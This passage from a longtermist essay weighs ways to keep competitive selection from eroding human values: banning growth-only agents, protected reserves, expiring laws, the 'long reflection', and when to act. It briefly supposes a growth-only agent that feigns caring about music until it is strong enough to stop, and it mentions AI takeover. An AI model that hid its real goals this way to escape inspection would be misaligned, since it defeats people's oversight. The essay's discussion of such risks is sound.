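One of Carlsmith's questioners suggested allowing every kind of value except growth for its own sake. Firms, states and cultures could keep competing, and far more variety would survive than under a Gardener with detailed preferences. Carlsmith agreed that growth-only agents worry him most, but other agents might also outcompete good ones, such as those that never consider whether their methods cause suffering.

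The ban would also be hard to define. If it covered any agent that gives growth more than 90 per cent of the weight in its decisions, selection would favour agents at 89 per cent, and lowering the limit to 80 would shift the advantage to agents at 79. A growth-only agent could also pretend to love music until it was strong enough to stop, so inspectors would have to determine its motives, which nobody can yet do reliably.

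A protected reserve would require less control over the rest of the world. Bostrom says eudaemonic agents need only a niche where they do well, and selection could continue at full strength elsewhere. The islanders in Assadi's example had a natural reserve until ships could reach them. Some people on the Andaman Islands still live by foraging, partly because Indian law forbids outsiders from landing on North Sentinel Island. Their way of life depends on the goodwill of a much stronger neighbour, and competition could change what that neighbour cares about.

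How much a reserve saves depends on what we want from it. If value is proportional to resources, a reserve with 1 per cent of the galaxy can save at most 1 per cent of what was possible, and Bostrom would still call the result a disaster. If it matters mainly that music and friendship continue somewhere, the reserve could save most of what matters. Selection would also continue inside the reserve. People who wanted to compete might leave, which would help the reserve keep its character, but a law against leaving would imprison them.

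Reversible limits would keep more options open. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to lapse after 19 years, because he thought the earth belonged to the living. More recently, the founders of Intelsat, the project that built the first global network of communications satellites, started with interim agreements and replaced them with permanent ones nine years later. Forethought says the temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States.

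If uploads thought a thousand times as fast as people, a law with a 20-year time limit would seem to them to last 20,000 years. Forethought suggests that some laws could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. Other limits could begin only when needed, for example once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's.

Selection continues in everything a limit doesn't cover, and if people don't renew the limit, selection resumes in the rest too. Those who stood to gain from competition might block renewal just when people needed the limit most. Or the limit might never expire, if the government used the time to reach the "lock-in escape velocity" that MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) also describes and people could no longer enforce the expiry date.

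### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill support a more ambitious delay, the "long reflection". Once people had reduced the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes to an acceptable level, they would spend a long time working out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps, such as settling other galaxies. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, reports that Ord proposed centuries or more and that MacAskill once said perhaps a million years.

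This would preserve the chance to choose, but selection would continue while people deliberated. A group growing as fast as the Amish could outnumber everyone else in about 300 years and then outvote them without persuading anyone. Ideas would compete too, and a catchy theory of value could spread faster than a true one.

Hanson's main objection is that irreversible change is extremely common. Many small choices, made by people who influence one another, can add up within decades to something that would be extremely hard to undo. For example, fifty years of building roads and suburbs can make a country dependent on cars without anyone having decided that it should be. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger coordination than preventing nuclear war, and Hanson says that this coordination would deserve the name "world government".

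A commenter replied that a long reflection could allow changes that were very hard to reverse, as long as reversal was possible in principle and society kept looking for the truth. Hanson answered that if we ignore the cost, hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible. The distinction still seems useful for a few steps that can't be undone at any expense, such as launching a probe to another galaxy at nearly the speed of light. Rebuilding a country's suburbs, by contrast, would be very expensive but possible. A reflection that postponed only steps like the probe launch would avoid much of Hanson's objection.

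Even a short list of banned steps could be hard to enforce. Another commenter could not imagine people paying for Alzheimer's research while banning, for the next thousand years, anything that extended life beyond 120. The commenter thought people might be able to delay technologies that were very expensive and offered no clear personal benefit. Probes to other galaxies fit that description.

Hanson also fears that the reflection might never end, because people would get used to a static world of debate and come to think of it as ideal. If ending it required all 100 groups to agree, and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of ending it would be less than 1 per cent. A simple majority could end it much more easily, but could also make a popular mistake permanent. Hanson would rather have an unrestrained age of uploads than an eternal reflection, whereas the writer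 who posted his criticisms thought endless reflection was better than letting economic pressure reshape our values.

The pause might make people worse at reflecting. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the worry that limits on physical progress could weaken our rationality and capacity for moral progress. An engineer whose bridge collapses learns that the calculations were wrong, but a society that spent 10,000 years on philosophy might get little feedback of that kind about its mistakes.

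Starting the pause would also be hard. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* describes the objection that this would require large, irreversible decisions about things like global governance, which are some of the decisions the pause was meant to postpone.

In 2026, Forethought proposed aiming for "viatopia", a state of society that is on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. This need not involve stopping change for centuries, so it avoids some of Hanson's objections. But it is much vaguer, so inspectors would find it harder to check than whether anyone had launched a probe. People could disagree for decades about whether their society was on course, because none of them could describe the future it was meant to reach.

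### Acting early or waiting

People who take control early may make mistakes that more thought would have prevented. If they wait, competition may have changed the values of whoever makes the choice. A calculation with invented numbers shows how these dangers pull in opposite directions. Suppose people today have a 40 per cent chance of choosing the wrong values, and each century of reflection halves it. Suppose also that in each century there is a 10 per cent chance that competition gives power to agents who no longer care about what we value. The chance of good control after t centuries is

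(1 − 0.4 × 0.5^t) × 0.9^t

This chance is 60 per cent now, rises to 72 per cent after one century and 73 per cent after two, then falls to 64 per cent after four. If competition were three times as dangerous, waiting even one century would reduce it to 56 per cent. For uploads that reproduced in days, the same amount of selection might take only months.

Waiting helps only if people can improve. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people may be so bad at philosophy, and so unaware of it, that extra time or helpful AI would not be enough. They might first have to correct their own flaws, and might fail. If the 40 per cent chance of error never fell, waiting would only make things worse.

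Waiting could also show whether control is necessary. Suppose competition would preserve all value if defence in space proved easier than attack, and none otherwise. Greenblatt's 80 per cent chance of easy defence then makes C equal to 0.8. If control has a 50 per cent chance of going well and bad control is worth nothing, acting now is worth 0.5. Waiting, and acting only if defence proves hard, is worth

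0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

If defence had only a 20 per cent chance of being easier, late control would need more than a 37.5 per cent chance of going well for waiting to be better than acting now. People would also have to learn whether defence is easier from physics or small experiments, since finding out from a war between stars would probably be too late.

Recent work suggests that we may not be able to wait long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let countries make commitments they can never take back, such as a promise to retaliate after an attack even if retaliating hurts them too. Forethought expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. These are judgements about technology that doesn't exist yet, and the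 one-third figure is a rough personal estimate.

In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) use this kind of argument to reject the view that reducing existential risk should be our overwhelming priority. They argue that people can also affect the long-term future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in.

Some lock-in might happen without any government choosing it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a population whose values affect one another and the AI systems they use. When developers give the AI a fixed set of values, it keeps pulling the values of different groups closer, even if the groups have little influence on each other. If the AI also anchors the norms of the wider society, social change may slow. The effect is greater when a few people have very many connections. The mathematical model shows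 how this process could work, but not how strong it is in real societies. If it is roughly right, though, companies that choose an AI's values already exercise a weak form of control.

Slowing AI development would give people more time to think before the most powerful systems arrived. Forethought describes the main difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which China might race ahead if the United States slowed down. It is more hopeful than this suggests, because leaders of both countries would probably dislike an economy that doubled every six months. Spies would also make racing hard to hide, so each country could respond to what the other did. One alternative is to let a single country build a large enough lead that it could slow down without being overtaken, but this would also make it easier for that country to rule everyone else.

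Early action is less dangerous when people can undo it. If countries agreed not to launch probes to other stars for 20 years and the ban proved unnecessary, they would have lost about one part in 250 million of the reachable galaxies, by Ord's estimate. A permanent constitution enforced by AI would be riskier, because people might have no way to repeal it if it proved to be a mistake.
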